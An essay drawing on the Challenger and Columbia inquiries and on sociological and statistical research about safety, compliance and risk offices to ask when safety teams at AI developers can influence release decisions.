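The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) traced the cause to a joint between two segments of the right-hand booster rocket. Each joint had two rubber O-rings to stop hot gas from escaping. Some employees of Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, had worried about these seals for some time. In an August 1985 memo, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces, the engineer Arnold Thompson warned that the problem had recently become acute.

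On 27 January the forecast for the next morning's launch was 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol's engineers in Utah raised the alarm, and that evening they held a long conference call with managers at the launch site in Florida and at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, presented their recommendation that NASA not launch unless the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C) or above, the lowest temperature on any previous flight.

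The Rogers Commission heard that the engineers had a physical argument and some evidence from flights. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist, explained that rubber hardens in the cold, so sealing the joint would be like pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. A hard ring would take longer to seal, and by then the backup ring might not work either. After the flight at 53°F in January 1985, he had found jet-black grease between the rings, a sign that gas had got past the first one. Somebody on the line pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly answered that the damage on the colder flight was much worse. When NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, and that he and Thompson had been trying to get data on the rubber's resilience since October.

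The engineers could have made a stronger argument from the flight records. The discussion on the night before the Challenger launch focused on flights with damage. When the Rogers Commission later included flights without damage, it found that damage had occurred on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer and on all four at 63°F or colder.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, had contrary evidence from two tests at 30°F in which an O-ring had responded quickly enough to seal. At the hearings, the astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the commission, asked whether these tests had used an actual joint, and Mulloy said they had used a test device.

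### How the burden of proof moved

George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch criterion the night before a launch. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about 30.

In that meeting Jerald Mason, Thiokol's senior manager there, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and Thompson kept arguing, one with a sketch of the joint and the other with photographs of the soot, and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision without consulting the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA that the data were inconclusive and that it now recommended launching.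 It argued that the O-rings could survive three times the worst erosion so far, and that the second ring would seal if the first did not. Nobody spoke when a NASA manager asked for further comments.

Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening, he and his colleagues were instead looking for a way to prove that the motor would not work, and they couldn't find one. He said he realised only days later that the roles had switched. Boisjoly had noticed the switch during the meeting.

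Such a proof was never available. The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the commission, remarked to Boisjoly that five of the seals had held even on the day of the accident, so a proof that they would all fail would have been false. The engineers did have good reason to doubt that the launch was safe. That doubt would have been enough to stop the countdown under NASA's usual rule, which was to launch only if the contractor showed that the shuttle was ready. But NASA applied a different rule that night, and the doubt counted for almost nothing, even though nobody had learned much more about O-rings.

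The participants disagreed about who changed the rule. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative in Florida, testified to the Rogers Commission that NASA had directed the company to reassess because it found the 53°F recommendation unacceptable. Mulloy denied that NASA had directed anything. Lund and Mason remembered a calm, rational discussion. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. I think it would be a mistake to look for one person who announced the change.

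 A customer who rejects a recommendation and asks for more evidence has already moved the burden of proof, whether or not anyone mentions it.

### Why the top of NASA did not know

The people with final responsibility for the launch never heard about the two-hour argument. Mulloy and his manager, Stanley Reinartz, reported to Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, and Aldrich reported to Jesse Moore at headquarters. At about 5 a.m. Mulloy and Reinartz told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that the engineers had resolved it. Lucas was outside the chain that decided on launches and did not pass this on. He later testified that he would have objected if he had known how many Thiokol engineers opposed the flight.

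Mulloy telephoned Aldrich late that night to tell him that rough seas had driven back the ships due to recover the boosters, which put some parachutes at risk. NASA's written launch criteria included limits on the weather in the recovery area, but no criterion covered the temperature of the joints. Mulloy therefore regarded the O-ring dispute as a matter for his own level and did not mention it, so Aldrich did not learn about the risk to the crew.

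Something similar happened on the launch pad the next morning. Inspectors measured about 8°F (−13°C) on part of the right-hand booster. According to the Rogers Commission, they did not report it, because there was no launch criterion for surface temperature.

### Vaughan's explanation

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules when they decided to launch the shuttle. She had begun her years of research expecting to find that they knowingly broke rules under pressure to launch.

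Her best-known concept, the normalisation of deviance, describes how people come to accept results that their own earlier standards treated as a warning. The joint's designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings. When engineers first found damage, in 1981, they analysed it, decided that there was enough margin, and formally accepted the risk. They then compared slightly worse damage with the damage they had already accepted, and each safe return of the shuttle made the next acceptance easier to justify. The warnings were also hard to interpret at the time, because a flight with damage might be followed by several without any.

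Vaughan's other concept, structural secrecy, is how an organisation's division of labour, reporting rules and specialised language keep people from knowing what their colleagues know, even when nobody means to hide it. Aldrich's testimony to the Rogers Commission contains an example. NASA logged every flight anomaly and sent the reports through his office, but the booster project did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so he received no reports of it. The funding for new booster casings, which might have alerted him, went through a different office.

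The Rogers Commission described much the same history, in which managers failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. But it judged the people involved more harshly, accusing Marshall's management of a tendency to contain serious problems instead of reporting them upward. Some of the testimony supports this harsher view. Judson Lovingood, Reinartz's deputy, had recommended telling Aldrich about the dispute, and Reinartz confirmed that he decided not to, a choice that the reporting rules made easy to defend but did not require.

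### Columbia

NASA redesigned the joint and reorganised its safety work after 1986. On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck Columbia's left wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that engineers and managers had made three separate requests for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but NASA never obtained the images. The Board counted at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage.

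The engineers' requests for images failed for reasons consistent with Simon's and Vaughan's work. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the head of the mission management team looked for a formal "requirement" for images, found none, and had the inquiry to the military stopped. The engineers assessing the damage had sent their request through the engineering department instead of the mission's own chain, which made it look like a technical wish rather than an operational need. They also needed images to assess the damage, but needed an assessment of the damage to justify the images. The board noted that they had to prove the situation was unsafe, when the usual requirement was to prove that it was safe.

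The engineers' doubts also got lost. They had estimated the damage with a model based on tests with pieces of about three cubic inches, but the foam that hit the wing measured about 1,900. A slide for managers mentioned this difference at the bottom, under a title suggesting that the test data were conservative. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board commented that explanations and supporting information drop out as reports move from analysts to senior leaders.

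Harold Gehman, who chaired the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, told Congress it was unknown whether images would have saved the crew, as Furniss reported for FlightGlobal. The board still judged that the programme's management practices were as much a cause of the accident as the foam. It had invited Vaughan to one of its hearings, and its report includes a chapter on the similarities to the Challenger accident.

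We can't infer from two disasters how often these mechanisms do harm, because investigators study the fatal flights, and the same routines presumably preceded dozens of flights that landed safely. But Columbia shows that an agency can repair the part that failed in an earlier accident, reorganise its safety staff, and still require its engineers to prove that a danger exists before it lets them investigate.

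### The threshold, the default and the deadline

This suggests that, at AI developers, whoever sets the threshold, the default and the deadline has largely settled the question before testing starts, as the invented trial with 40 novices illustrates.

Whether the model passes depends on the threshold. If the company worries only about an improvement of 50 percentage points or more, the model passes, since even the top of the confidence interval is below that. If it worries about 10 points or more, the best estimate is already above the threshold.

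When the evidence is inconclusive, the same testing can lead to different decisions depending on the company's default. Suppose the threshold is 30 points and the testers' interval for a model runs from below 30 up to 45. A company that releases models unless testers show them to be dangerous will release this one, while a company that holds models back until testers show them to be safe enough will hold it.

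The deadline determines how often the evidence will be inconclusive. If the model really raised the novices' success rate from 30 to 45 percent, a trial with 20 people in each group would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in six. The testers would need about 160 people in each group to find it four times in five, and they can't recruit that many if the launch is in three weeks. If the default is to release when the evidence is inconclusive, a short deadline therefore leads to many releases, even if no one pressures the testers.

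Published safety frameworks with thresholds make some of these choices visible, but developers usually keep the deadline for a particular launch internal. Testers will have the most influence where they helped set the terms, or where a result is so far from the threshold that no reasonable default could change the decision.

The comparison with NASA has limits. A frontier developer may have fewer layers of management between a tester and the chief executive, and so fewer people who could fail to pass on doubts. It can also withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, while NASA could not call a shuttle back after ignition. But a failed launch is obvious within minutes and a harmful model may not be, so a company could accept small deviations for longer without discovering the harm, and use each apparently uneventful release to justify the next. Safety staff also lack the veto that Thiokol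 held as a company. Hardy would not launch over the contractor's objection, so Thiokol could block a launch until its own managers gave up that power. At OpenAI, the chief executive may decide without the Safety Advisory Group.

### Why staff might want the question fixed

Fixed questions can protect experts as well as control them. A rule that everyone accepted six months ago is harder to argue away the night before a launch, and the person who invokes it doesn't have to win a debate with a customer or a chief executive.

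The Challenger hearings support this. Gene Thomas, the launch director, told the Rogers Commission that NASA would not have launched below 53°F if the launch criteria had included that minimum. Mulloy would then have been the one asking for a change, so his complaint about a new criterion on the eve of a launch would have supported the engineers. His telephone call about the recovery ships is further evidence, because the weather limit was only advisory and still brought the matter to Aldrich before midnight.

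But people also use a written rule to decide what they can ignore, as the inspectors who measured 8°F did. People can disagree about what a rule means, too. McDonald believed that the booster was qualified only down to 40°F and asked how NASA could fly below that. Mulloy answered that the limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this was absurd, because such a large mass of propellant would stay warm for hours in almost any cold.

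Someone can also waive a rule quietly. After an earlier flight came back with erosion on a backup O-ring, Mulloy had placed a formal constraint on further launches. He then waived it for six flights in a row, and neither Aldrich, Moore nor Thomas knew about the constraint or the waivers. The Rogers Commission found that NASA's system had not required all levels of management to consider them. For safety staff, a threshold agreed in advance is therefore worth most when someone senior must sign off any exception and the people who wrote the threshold find out about it.

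## When do specialist offices inside organisations gain influence, and when are they absorbed?

Someone has to defend a threshold once a launch is at stake, and large organisations usually give that job to a specialist office, such as a safety department, a compliance unit or a chief risk officer. Some of these offices change what their organisation does. Others are absorbed, meaning that they keep their name and staff but end up serving the people they were supposed to check. Sociologists have written about absorption since the 1940s, mostly using case studies. Statistical tests of what makes an office effective came much later, and their results partly conflict.

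### The Tennessee Valley Authority and the farm colleges

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to control floods, generate electricity and improve farming in a poor region of the American South. Private power companies fought it, so it needed local support. The sociologist Philip Selznick did fieldwork at the agency in the early 1940s and published his findings in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949).

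The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) said it worked through the region's own institutions. It handed much of its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges and their extension services, which sent advisers to teach farmers new methods. The colleges also helped choose which farms would try out the fertiliser the TVA made. They had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, the lobby that the New Deal's farm programmes strengthened. These allies then defended the TVA in Washington, including its electricity business.

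Selznick argued that the TVA gave up some of its original aims in return for this support. The extension services mostly worked with better-off farmers and did little for tenants or black farmers. The TVA's agricultural staff shared the colleges' outlook and resisted other federal agencies that wanted to help poor farmers or conserve soil in the valley. The TVA at first bought wide belts of land around its reservoirs so that the public could use and protect the shoreline. The agricultural staff wanted that land to stay in private farming, and they eventually got the agency to buy much less.

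He called this co-optation, which means bringing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or policymaking to avert a threat. In formal co-optation, the outsiders get a visible role and some of the responsibility but little power. In informal co-optation, they get a real share of the power, as the colleges did, often without public acknowledgement.

*Power Plays* (SUNY Press), a later reanalysis of the TVA's early history, puts more weight on New Deal conflicts, policy networks and "ruthless domination". If that is right, the agency's aims changed because one side won a fight, not only because an alliance had unintended effects.

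The colleges that the TVA co-opted changed the agency, although people often use "co-optation" for critics who join an organisation and then go quiet. The colleges could have this influence because they kept their own budgets, staff and allies in Congress. A prominent critic whom an AI developer hires joins alone, and then depends on the company for pay and access to its models. That looks more like formal co-optation, unless the critic keeps a following whose support the company needs.

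### Structures that nobody uses

An office can also lack influence from the start. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because society expects them to. Such a structure brings legitimacy and resources whether or not it helps anyone do the work. Because applying it strictly might interfere with the work, organisations decouple it from daily practice while keeping it visible to outsiders.

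The two sociologists had studied American schools, where the pattern was easy to see. School districts carefully checked teachers' certificates and sorted pupils into grades, but administrators rarely inspected lessons. Everyone assumed that a certified teacher with a class of the right grade was teaching properly.

Decoupling can happen even when a company adopts a safety procedure sincerely, because overloaded managers may go on working as before. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) point out in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* that this is particularly likely when no office or expert monitors progress. A specialist office can therefore keep other rules from being ignored, though the office may itself exist only on paper.

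Outsiders have trouble telling whether an AI developer's safety team has gained influence or been absorbed. They can read the company's safety framework and the system card for a new model, but they usually can't find out whether a test result changed a decision or the company had already settled on the launch.

### Compliance staff who changed the question

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied offices that clearly had influence. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left open much of what employers had to do to comply, so they hired specialists to work it out. Edelman argues in *Working Law* that the law's breadth and ambiguity gave managers a critical role in deciding what it meant from day to day.

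In a 1993 study, Edelman, Howard Erlanger and John Lande interviewed people who handled discrimination complaints inside companies. The complaint handlers tended to treat the law as a general standard of fairness, much the same as good management. They wanted to restore smooth working relations, so they often recast discrimination claims as ordinary managerial problems. A complaint that a supervisor was racist could become a case of poor communication, which the company could resolve without deciding whether the supervisor had broken the law.

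"Diversity" went through a similar change. In *Diversity rhetoric and the managerialization of law*, Edelman, Fuller and Mara-Drita (2001) found that management writers had come to use the word for many differences that civil rights law does not mention, such as personality and lifestyle, and justified diversity largely as good for business. Kalev and colleagues cite critics who complain that some trainers counted parents and smokers as diverse groups, which drew attention away from the people the law protected.

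These specialists did reframe the legal question of whether an employer had violated somebody's rights as one of whether the company managed its workforce well. The new question was much more comfortable for the employer. According to Edelman, it also spread back into the legal system, as judges began to treat the existence of antidiscrimination policies as a sign of fair treatment without examining whether the policies worked.

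We therefore have to ask both whether a specialist office can reframe a question and in which direction it does so. Suppose an AI company's safety team starts by working on the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon, and product managers then extend "safety" to cover whether the model is reliable and polite. The team may get more staff and be invited to more meetings, while a shrinking share of its work protects people who never chose to use the model.

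Translation of this kind isn't always harmful. Edelman, Erlanger and Lande acknowledged that making the law part of ordinary management might extend the law's reach, because managers act on problems they recognise as their own. A safety researcher who explains that a dangerous failure would also be expensive may get it fixed sooner. But this argument gives managers no reason to deal with dangers that cost the company nothing.

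Bank risk officers are a more alarming example. Around 2000, regulators introduced policies to control risk-taking, and many banks appointed chief risk officers. These banks' holdings of new and untested derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) then rose sharply. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), by Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin, suggests that the risk officers encouraged this because they had come to see their job as maximising returns for a given level of risk. Pernell said in an American Sociological Association press release that the officers tried to shrink the banks' safety margins, on the theory that these did nothing for shareholders.

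Pernell's second explanation, as the University of Toronto reports it, is that appointing a senior risk officer led everyone else to think someone was already handling risk, so other managers had less reason to police their own behaviour. An AI developer could have the same problem if engineers assume that the safety team will catch whatever they miss. The study's evidence comes from banks' derivative holdings, so its account of what risk officers and their colleagues were thinking is partly inference.

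### Reputation and outside allies

In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter compared the Post Office, the Department of Agriculture and the Department of the Interior between 1862 and 1928 to explain how some American agencies gained the freedom to pursue their own ideas. He calls an agency autonomous if it acts on its own preferences and politicians defer to it, even when they would have chosen something else. Carpenter argued that, to become autonomous, an agency needs distinct goals, the ability to carry them out, and a reputation for competence among many different groups. Politicians then find it politically damaging to refuse what the agency wants.

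In 1902 Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture, began feeding borax and other preservatives to young volunteers, whom the newspapers called the "Poison Squad". He also spent years building support among women's clubs, doctors, state food officials and some manufacturers. These groups had little else in common, so his opponents couldn't dismiss the campaign as the work of one lobby. Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act in 1906 and gave Wiley's bureau the job of examining suspect products.

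Wiley's superiors could still bypass him. In 1908 the secretary of agriculture, with President Theodore Roosevelt's support, set up a board of outside scientists to review disputed findings. The board disagreed with Wiley about sodium benzoate, a common preservative, and he resigned in 1912 after further conflicts. The European Commission did something similar when it replaced its scientific advisers on the milk hormone.

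Carpenter compares three departments, and he knew how each had fared when he began to explain it. An agency's reputation is also hard to separate from the popularity of what it proposed, since rural voters would probably have welcomed home mail delivery from almost any organisation. His argument is most convincing where he shows officials creating demand, as Wiley did when he turned food chemistry into a public cause.

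Safety staff can also build a scientific reputation, but Wiley, as a government official, could speak directly to the public. Safety staff usually need their employer's approval to publish or to discuss unreleased models, so management controls much of what they could build a reputation on.

### Tools that other people need

An office can gain influence inside an organisation by making something its colleagues come to rely on. Matthew Hall, Anette Mikes and Yuval Millo (2014), in *How do risk managers become influential?*, followed risk managers at two UK-based banks for five years. They studied how the risk managers kept up personal connections with decision makers and how they adopted, used and reworked tools, which the researchers called toolmaking.

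The three researchers also wrote about the banks for the *Harvard Business Review* in 2013, calling them Saxon and Anglo. The two risk groups had similar formal standing, but Saxon's took part in important work throughout the bank, while Anglo's had little visibility outside its own specialism. One of the main differences was that Saxon's risk managers developed tools that let other managers use their expertise, which gave the rest of the bank a reason to involve them before making a decision.

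A risk group's influence depends partly on how its tool is designed. Managers will ignore the tool whenever they can if nobody outside the group can understand it, but if it runs well without its makers, managers can keep using it and leave them out of meetings. Risk staff seem to be in the best position when colleagues can read the results easily but still need an expert to interpret them in unusual cases.

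An office's influence also depends on what its tools contain. In *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count*, Mikes distinguished risk offices that concentrate on measurement from those that also give senior managers scenarios and expert opinions. A scenario can lead managers to ask a question that nobody had chosen to measure, because they have to consider something that isn't yet in the figures.

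Five years of observation can show in detail how people used a tool, but a sample of two banks is too small to establish how often toolmaking works. Influence may also come before the tools. A risk group that already has the chief executive's confidence will find it easier to get its reports onto the agenda, and the reports will then look like the source of its influence.

AI safety teams have many opportunities to make tools. Product teams can't easily launch a model without the evaluations that a safety framework requires, or without software that monitors misuse. But automation could weaken the safety teams' position, because a company that can run the whole test suite without the people who wrote it may see less need to consult them.

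### Diversity programmes at 708 workplaces

Case studies can show how an office gained influence but not whether such offices usually do. Kalev and colleagues tested this on a large scale by asking which diversity programmes changed who became a manager. For 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002, they combined a survey of personnel policies with the annual reports on race and sex that American employers file with the federal government.

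They compared each workplace with itself before and after it adopted a programme, allowing for changes that affected all workplaces in the same year. The table shows the average change in the odds that a manager belonged to each group. The odds are the share of managers in the group divided by the share outside it. A dash means they found no statistically significant effect.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
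|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | – | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training | – | −7% | – |
| Diversity ratings of managers | +6% | – | −8% |
| Networking programme | +8% | – | −9% |
| Mentoring programme | – | +24% | – |

The first three programmes made a particular person or group responsible for progress, and they had the most consistent effects. The others tried to change managers' attitudes or help individual employees, and their effects were mixed. Training was by far the most common of these. By 2002, 39 percent of the workplaces had used it, while 19 percent had a diversity committee and 11 percent had full-time diversity staff.

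Even the best programmes had small effects in absolute terms. At the average workplace that set up a committee, the share of managers who were black women rose from 1.4 to 1.8 percent.

Making someone responsible also helped some of the weaker programmes work better. At companies with federal contracts, which usually had to put someone in charge of compliance, white women and black men made gains after diversity training. At other companies, training was followed by losses for white and black women. In *How Firms Turn Middle Managers into Diversity Leaders*, Kalev and Dobbin later followed more than 800 firms over three decades and again found that task forces worked well, while policies that existed mainly on paper often backfired.

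Kalev and colleagues compared each workplace with itself, so lasting differences between progressive and conservative employers can't explain the results. The results also held up when they checked for unusual changes two and three years before each programme began, and when they repeated the analysis using only workplaces that eventually adopted it. But they didn't assign the programmes at random, so a new chief executive who set up a committee and began promoting more women in the same year could still account for part of the effect.

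The study is less informative about reframing. Federal law had already set the goal that a committee pursued when it raised the number of black managers, and the researchers could count progress towards that goal in every workplace. The survey recorded whether an office existed but not how much power it had, and the data can't show whether women and black employees reached the executive ranks.

These results also complicate Edelman's account. Yael Plitmann's *Authentic Compliance with a Symbolic Legal Standard?* contrasts two groups of scholars. One group, which includes Kalev and her colleagues, thinks employers sincerely want to comply but don't know what works. Edelman's group sees most compliance as symbolic. Both could be right about different programmes. A company may run training mainly to protect itself in court and still have a committee that changes whom it promotes.

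### Risk officers and bank losses

Banks are a closer comparison for AI developers, because their risk staff have to restrain colleagues who earn more by taking risks. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large, publicly listed American bank holding companies, which held 78 percent of the banking system's assets in 2007. They scored each bank's risk management on six features:

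- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether an independent director with experience in finance sat on the board's risk committee
- whether that committee met more often than the average one

The measure of each bank's exposure to large losses was the average fall in its share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. For the typical bank, that fall was 4.7 percent.

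Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with stronger risk management before the financial crisis did better during it. Banks whose risk-management score was one standard deviation higher in 2005–06 had 11 percent smaller share-price falls on their worst days of 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, the difference was about 5 percent when they compared banks with one another and about 13 percent when they compared each bank with itself over time. A 13 percent reduction would turn the typical bad-day fall of 4.7 percent into about 4.1 percent.

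These figures depend on the statistical adjustments. The simple correlation between a bank's score and its losses was not statistically significant, perhaps because the biggest banks had both stronger risk offices and riskier business. Ellul and Yerramilli also warn that a single change in a bank's appetite for risk could lead it both to cut its exposure and to strengthen its controls.

To get closer to the cause, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their controls between 1998 and 2000, and their result held. This method works only if the other banks' changes affected the bank's later losses solely through its own risk management. They are confident of that assumption, but it is open to doubt because banks of similar size also share markets and regulators. They conclude that changes in appetite for risk can't explain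 the whole result, which is weaker than claiming that the risk offices caused it.

They also found that banks that had suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management in the following years, and didn't strengthen it more than other banks did. Peter Hall thought that policy failures help discredit old ideas, but evidently an organisation can also have a serious failure and keep its old way of doing business.

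Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, were better placed to study cause and effect. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required publicly traded bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Using a sample of 94 banks from 2005 to 2015, the researchers compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that had already complied, and banks just above each size limit with banks just below it.

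The researchers found no sign that risk committees reduced risk at banks. Appointing a chief risk officer had no effect in the comparison around the size limit, and the other comparison gave weak evidence that it increased risk. Banks became less risky after the law passed, but the researchers couldn't attribute this to the new offices.

Risk officers may still be useful despite this result. Balasubramanyan and colleagues tested the effect of having one, whereas Ellul and Yerramilli measured the officer's rank and pay and the quality of the board's oversight. Ellul and Yerramilli also used a broader definition of risk officer, which included chief lending, compliance and credit officers with responsibility for the whole bank. By that definition, every bank in their sample had one by 2008. Balasubramanyan and colleagues looked only at banks that had to create the office, and those banks may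 have done the minimum. The law required the chief risk officer to report directly to the chief executive and the risk committee, but the researchers couldn't tell from public documents whether that happened.

The simplest way to reconcile the two studies is that a senior risk officer can restrain a bank when the board is informed, but the title alone is not enough. Less encouragingly, boards that already want caution may create strong risk offices, which then get credit for the bank's restraint. *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015) notes that the limited evidence suggests that a bank's overall governance determines the strength of its risk function. In that case, an AI developer might gain very little by copying a careful competitor's organisation chart.

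### Conditions for influence

Four conditions recur in this research, and the evidence for them varies a great deal in quality.

Giving a named person or group responsibility has the best statistical support, because consistent gains followed it at the 708 workplaces. The banks that Dodd-Frank forced to appoint risk officers show its limits. This may be because a diversity officer had a number to raise, which federal officials might check, while a bank's risk officer had to decide how much risk was too much as colleagues argued that more would be profitable. The head of safety at an AI developer has a job closer to the risk officer's, so the diversity results probably overstate what a similar appointment would achieve there.

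There is some evidence that banks do better when their risk officers have access to the board. In Ellul and Yerramilli's index, smaller losses and fewer bad loans in the crisis were associated mainly with the quality of the board's oversight, and less with the risk officer's pay. Balasubramanyan and colleagues summarise a study by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, which found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008. Having a risk committee made no difference by itself. But when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over a longer period, neither part of their index had a significant effect on its own, so access to the board may help only when combined with other things, or mainly in a crisis.

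The evidence that specialist offices gain influence by controlling a tool others need comes from the two British banks and from historical cases such as the Treasury's forecasts. Nobody in this literature has measured the effect across many organisations. Still, safety staff can do more to bring about this condition themselves than any of the others, since they can build a better test without a new reporting line.

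Carpenter's agencies support the case for outside allies, and so do some of the results on diversity. Kalev and colleagues found that signing a federal contract did not by itself diversify management, but that white women and black men gained ground after the government reviewed an employer's compliance. Both groups, and black women, gained after discrimination lawsuits. The TVA case shows that allies have their own aims and may expect something in return. Allies also need to know what is happening inside the organisation. Wiley could address doctors and women's clubs while he held office, but a safety researcher who is bound by a confidentiality agreement, and who lacks the protection that some laws give to compliance posts, may be able to tell similar groups very little.

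## What have interview studies found among ethics and safety staff at technology companies?

Since the late 2010s, researchers have interviewed technology workers whose job is to raise awkward questions about their employer's products. Most worked on fairness, privacy or product ethics, and the best-known studies predate the current generation of AI models. The interviews are still useful because staff can describe disagreements that never appear in a published policy or a system card.

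### The ethics owners

After scandals such as the one over Cambridge Analytica's role in the 2016 US election, several Silicon Valley companies put people in charge of ethics. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) called these people "ethics owners", after the corporate jargon for whoever oversees a project across the organisation. They interviewed 17 people from well-known companies with more than 1,000 employees and sizeable offices in California, and did fieldwork that included ethics owners' meetings. Two of the 17 were outspoken tech workers without supervisory duties, and the rest were team leaders or other senior staff.

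Technology companies wanted their ethics staff to turn outside criticism into procedures that engineers could follow. Metcalf and colleagues found that three beliefs common in the industry limited how the staff did this. Meritocracy, the belief that success reflects ability, made the people who built a product seem best qualified to judge its ethics. Engineers could then dismiss a feared harm as technically unrealistic. Technological solutionism, the belief that social problems have technical solutions, led companies towards checklists and software for measuring bias. Market fundamentalism, the belief that the best ideas will succeed in the market, meant that an ethics practice had to avoid hurting profits. One interviewee promoted ethics work by saying that it never makes a company money but "can save you a lot of money".

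As a result, ethics came to cover whatever the company was "not yet doing but is capable of doing", as Metcalf and colleagues put it. Ethics owners could fill gaps in existing procedures, but had no obvious way to propose that the company give up something profitable. Some still changed the criteria. One turned the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guideline for screening out problematic customers. Others wanted to add a measure of ethics to annual performance reviews, which rewarded revenue, launches and clicks. They discussed how hard this was at nearly every meeting the researchers attended.

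Moss and Metcalf, in *Ethics Owners* (2020), described the role more fully, again from interviews and observation. They listed six tensions that ethics owners faced, including that it is easier to argue for limiting a harm than for adding a benefit, and that the company's usual metrics often can't measure the effects of their work. Ethics owners also had information only about the product's users, although their job was to understand its effect on everyone. That would be a bigger problem for a team working on biological weapons risks, since most of the potential victims would never have used the model.

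At a seminar described in Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020), Moss said that ethics owners gained influence mainly by spreading ideas among colleagues and their counterparts at other companies. Some were already exchanging case studies of successes and failures at semi-secret gatherings. This resembles the slow influence that Carol Weiss saw in government research and is just as hard to trace to a particular decision.

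### Volunteers and the call for a veto

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people, 21 of them in the United States, who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations. Eleven did this work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. The researchers were themselves at Accenture, Spotify and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include large technology companies.

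Management had not asked these volunteers to examine any question, so they first had to persuade managers that there was one to examine. Many participants said the subject could be "taboo" in their organisation, which usually acted only after bad publicity or under legal pressure. This is close to what Bachrach and Baratz called a nondecision, in which an issue is kept off the agenda.

The volunteers relied heavily on their companies' fear of embarrassment. Some asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. One person took screenshots of bad results and shared them with influential colleagues. Others argued that fixing a problem before launch was much cheaper than fixing it afterwards. In several cases, the company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to be deployed.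 The volunteers did change what their companies checked, but Rakova and colleagues note that some risked their careers to do so, and that the work often didn't count in their performance evaluations.

Rakova and colleagues then presented their early findings at a workshop, where 13 groups of people from industry, universities, government and civil society discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups said the company should first ask whether a system was appropriate at all, and stop work if it was not, before asking how to make it fair. They wanted individual employees with whistleblower protection, oversight committees, board members and investors all to have a veto that nobody could overrule.

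This was a much larger demand than most of the interviewees' tactics implied, and it came from a self-selected audience that included people with no technology company job to lose. Giving many people a permanent veto also means that one mistaken objection can end a useful project. A company could reduce this risk by giving the veto to fewer people or letting it expire, but either change would make the veto easier for management to get around.

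*Who Can Say No?* (2026) has since made the same demand of frontier developers. It asks companies to state publicly who can stop the training or deployment of a system, rather than only recommend stopping it, and compares this power to a rocket launch, where any one station can hold the launch by calling "no-go". People with this power can also give it up under pressure, as Thiokol's managers did before the Challenger launch.

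### Persuading product teams without authority

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues studied staff who had to put their companies' AI principles into practice. The researchers called these staff "ethics entrepreneurs", meaning people who try to change an institution from within by winning support for new practices. The staff struggled because companies put product launches first, ethics was hard to express in the metrics that companies rewarded, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they depended on. Much of their influence therefore depended on whether a particular product team would listen. Ali and colleagues also found that people took a considerable personal risk when they raised ethical problems, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

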